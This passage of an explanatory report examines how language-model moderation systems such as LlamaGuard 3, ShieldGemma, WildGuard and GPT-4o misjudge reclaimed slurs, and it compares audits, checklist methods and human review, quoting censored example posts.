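A positive gap means the model introduced the topic. Each topic's index is the share of positive gaps minus the share of negative ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the index for debate, conspiracy and politics was higher among comments it had wrongly flagged than among those it had correctly passed. The mention of a politician in one of the instructions' examples can't explain this difference, because the instructions were the same for both groups.

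The researchers acknowledge that an imagined situation isn't necessarily the reason for a verdict. For a more direct test, they put a short introduction in front of 5,000 benign comments and counted how many were flagged.

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "someone commented" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| "a colleague commented" | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
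| "a Democrat commented" | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| "a Republican commented" | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Naming the speaker changed some verdicts. Attributing the comments to a Republican more than doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong flags, from 49 to 107, while adding only eight to GPT-4 Turbo's. The effect is small, but it points to a risk in trying to solve the problem of reclaimed slurs by telling a model who the writer is. The model may use that information to interpret the post, or it may just flag some people's posts more readily than others'.

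The instructions in these tests did not define toxicity or include a moderation policy, so the results show how models judge by default. A site that supplies its own rules might get different results.

### An audit of eight systems on three slurs

*Policy Over Purpose*, from November 2026, tested systems that do work from a policy. It compared eight language-model systems with Perspective on the 300 posts from the annotation study. Four were made for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. The other four were general models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B.

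The researchers counted a post as reclaimed if most annotators saw pride or camaraderie in it, and as derogatory if most answered "neither". About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

| System or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37% |
| Calling every post derogatory | about 41% |
| Calling every post reclaimed | about 59% |
| GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, with added definitions | above 59% |
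| All other systems and versions | 59% or less |

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Across the systems, Cohen's kappa with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. Systems made for moderation did no better as a group than general models.

Agreement was highest for "b*tch" and lowest for the anti-Black slur, where kappa was negative for almost every system and the best value was 0.04. The researchers conclude that moderation fails most on language reclaimed within Black communities, which would match the complaints of Black users whose posts sites have removed. But the human labels for this slur are also the least reliable. The annotators' agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was −0.03, and if a majority label is close to random, no system can agree with it beyond chance. A kappa slightly below zero also means little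 with only 100 posts per slur.

The audit therefore can't show how much of the gap between the slurs comes from the models. A test limited to posts on which most Black annotators clearly agreed would be more informative, although it would include few posts.

### What counts as a correct answer

The labels create another difficulty because the annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group. The audit's basic instructions asked the general models whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory without mentioning that assumption, so the models were answering a different question from the annotators.

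When the annotators assumed nothing about the writer, 58.5% of their answers called the use derogatory. The first figure counts posts rather than answers, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a model that called most of the posts derogatory may have been closer to the annotators' view than its score suggests.

"Neither" is also a poor substitute for "derogatory" because it includes quotations, discussions of the slur and unrelated meanings, which Kurrek and colleagues had put in separate categories. If most annotators answered "neither" for the post about smoking, a system that sensibly left it alone would be marked wrong.

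The moderation systems raise a further problem because most of them do not say whether a slur is reclaimed. The researchers had to translate their outputs:

- **LlamaGuard 3** calls a text safe or unsafe and names a category of harm. "Unsafe" became "derogatory".
- **WildGuard** says whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. "Harmful" became "derogatory".
- **ShieldGemma** gives the probability that a text breaks a written policy. Anything above 0.5 became "derogatory".
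- **Perspective** gives an identity attack score. The threshold was 0.7.

Whether a post should be flagged is a separate question from whether it uses a slur in a derogatory way. Suppose a gay man affectionately calls his friends "f*gs" and threatens to beat up a neighbour in the same post. A system that flags the post for the threat is right, but the audit would record that it mistook a reclaimed slur for a derogatory one. Conversely, a mildly disparaging remark between friends may be derogatory without breaking any policy.

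How much this matters varies by system. LlamaGuard 3 put nearly all its flags in the hate category, for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so the translation seems reasonable for that system. The translation is weakest for WildGuard, which gives no category and was built for requests to chatbots, whereas the posts were not requests. WildGuard's 37% is good evidence that a site shouldn't use it to screen posts with slurs, but it is little evidence of whether the underlying model can recognise reclamation.

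Annotators in the study had already answered whether a moderation model should report the post, a question that fits these systems better. Comparing the flags with those answers, separately for writers inside and outside the group, would have avoided most of the translation.

### Whether a written policy helps

LlamaGuard 3's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur does not do. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of "f*ggot" and the anti-Black slur at high rates, so it seems to have reacted to the words despite its policy. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so when the model flags a reclaimed one, the policy may be at fault.

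To see whether clearer instructions would help, the researchers gave definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the general models and Omni-Moderation. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy. They could not steer LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard this way because those models have fixed outputs.

F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still below the 0.74 that a system would get by labelling every post as reclaimed.

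ShieldGemma also seems to have become more lenient in general. The average probability of a violation it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the anti-Black slur, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For "b*tch", the probability fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). A site could get much the same effect by raising its threshold for flagging posts.

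Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent in the models' explanations. "Reclamatory" even became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the anti-Black slur was *derogatory*. Without the definitions, the models more often cited features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags, and their explanations differed more from slur to slur. For example, "affectionately" was typical for "b*tch" and "LGBTQ" for "f*ggot".

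*Policy Over Purpose* concludes that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The repeated vocabulary supports part of this, since a model that justifies both verdicts with the same phrases gives little evidence of careful reading. But changes in wording and changes in verdicts have no common scale, and an F1 gain of 0.27 is not small.

It is also unclear whether the definitions caused the gain. The new instructions for the general models described the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a content moderation assistant. More importantly, they had it assume that the writer belonged to the group, so it was finally answering the same question as the annotators. Adding only that sentence to the old instructions would have shown whether the models lacked a definition or just the information about the writer.

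All eight systems are old by the standards of December 2026, and six of them are open models with no more than about nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The accuracy figures therefore describe systems that a site might still be running, but much stronger ones are now available. Those may pick up more of the clues in a post, but they still can't determine from the text who wrote "this n*gga DOUBLED DOWN????"

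### Separating the slur from the attack

Another approach is to stop asking for a single verdict. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, split the judgment into ten yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each in a separate conversation, so its answer to one can't influence the others. Among other things, the questions ask whether:

- the text contains an explicit slur,
- it is hostile or derogatory towards a protected group,
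- the writer endorses the hateful message or is quoting, reporting or joking,
- it dehumanises the group,
- it threatens or wishes harm.

A decision tree, a short sequence of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, turns the ten answers into a verdict. If someone writes "People who call us f*gs should be ashamed", the model can answer yes to the question about slurs and no to the one about endorsement. The tree can learn that this combination is usually harmless. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can see which answer led to it.

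The researchers compared the checklist with asking the same models directly whether a text was hate speech. The checklist had the higher AUC in 37 of the 40 comparisons, which covered eight models and five datasets. With Mistral 24B, it raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck.

The comparison favours the checklist somewhat, because the tree learned from labelled posts in other datasets while the direct question included no examples. Fully fine-tuned models are a harder test. Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on a large collection called Measuring Hate Speech, had an average AUC of 0.91 on other datasets, slightly above the checklist's 0.90. When HateXplain was the training data, the checklist's average was still 0.90, but the fine-tuned model's fell to 0.66. However, the checklist needs ten model calls for each post.

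Girón and colleagues report neither false positive rates nor separate results for posts with slurs, so it isn't known how many harmless uses of slurs their method would leave unflagged. There is some reason to doubt that it would help much, because the question about slurs comes first in the tree they examine in detail, and trees built on larger models relied on that question more. If slurs predict the label in the training data, a tree can again learn to treat them as a sign of toxicity, though this would at least be visible in the tree.

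The model is never asked whether the writer belongs to the group, and one of Girón and colleagues' examples shows why that matters. The post reads: "N*ggas be dirty as sh*t in real life on my kidss". The model answered that the post contains a slur, that the writer endorses the insult and that the language is dehumanising, and the tree classified it as hateful. Girón and colleagues describe the human label, "not hateful", as a clear mistake.

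The post may not be hate speech. The slur has the reclaimed spelling, and "on my kids" is probably an oath, so the writer could well be a Black person complaining about people they know. The complaint is rude, and a toxicity classifier might flag it even if it isn't hate speech. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it and about whom, information that neither the model nor the reader has. The tree also put the probability of hate speech at only 60%, which is hardly decisive.

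Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, use a different method to distinguish a word from its use. Their program first searches the post for terms from a vocabulary of 3,904 English entries, each with a description of its offensive and inoffensive meanings. A language model then uses the description to classify the term's use in the post as offensive or not, with instructions that cover quotations and reclaimed language. The descriptions could help with rare slurs and unfamiliar meanings, which a model might otherwise miss.

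However, the system also runs a second check, in which a language model looks for attacks on a group without consulting the vocabulary. A post passes only if both checks find nothing wrong, so the vocabulary can add flags but can't remove any that the second check raises. If the second check flags a post because of a reclaimed slur, the post stays flagged, however carefully the vocabulary describes the word's meanings.

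Liartis and colleagues argue that tone, target and phrasing are often enough to tell reclaimed from derogatory uses without information about the writer. The low agreement in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* is evidence against relying on these cues in short posts, at least for the three slurs studied there. Both conclusions could be right for different posts, since a proud statement about oneself contains more clues than a passing remark about someone else.

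### Posts that no automatic label fits

A site could try to guess the writer's identity from a profile or past posts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* opposes this because it would extend surveillance of the people it is meant to protect. Guessing would also introduce new errors, probably most often for people who keep their identity private.

Users could instead choose what they see, but a switch that hides every post with a particular slur works without regard to how the word is used, as the crudest classifier does. The researchers cite an earlier study in which a participant objected to such a switch for the anti-Black slur because it would hide posts by African Americans who use the word in its reclaimed sense.

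*Policy Over Purpose* suggests that human reviewers make the decisions that depend on who is speaking, and that the communities concerned help write the rules. Reviewers can read the conversation and the writer's earlier posts, as Kurrek and colleagues did when they rechecked labels from a satirical forum. Human review is slower and more expensive than automatic flagging, and reviewers may still disagree about whether a post should stay up even when they know who wrote it.
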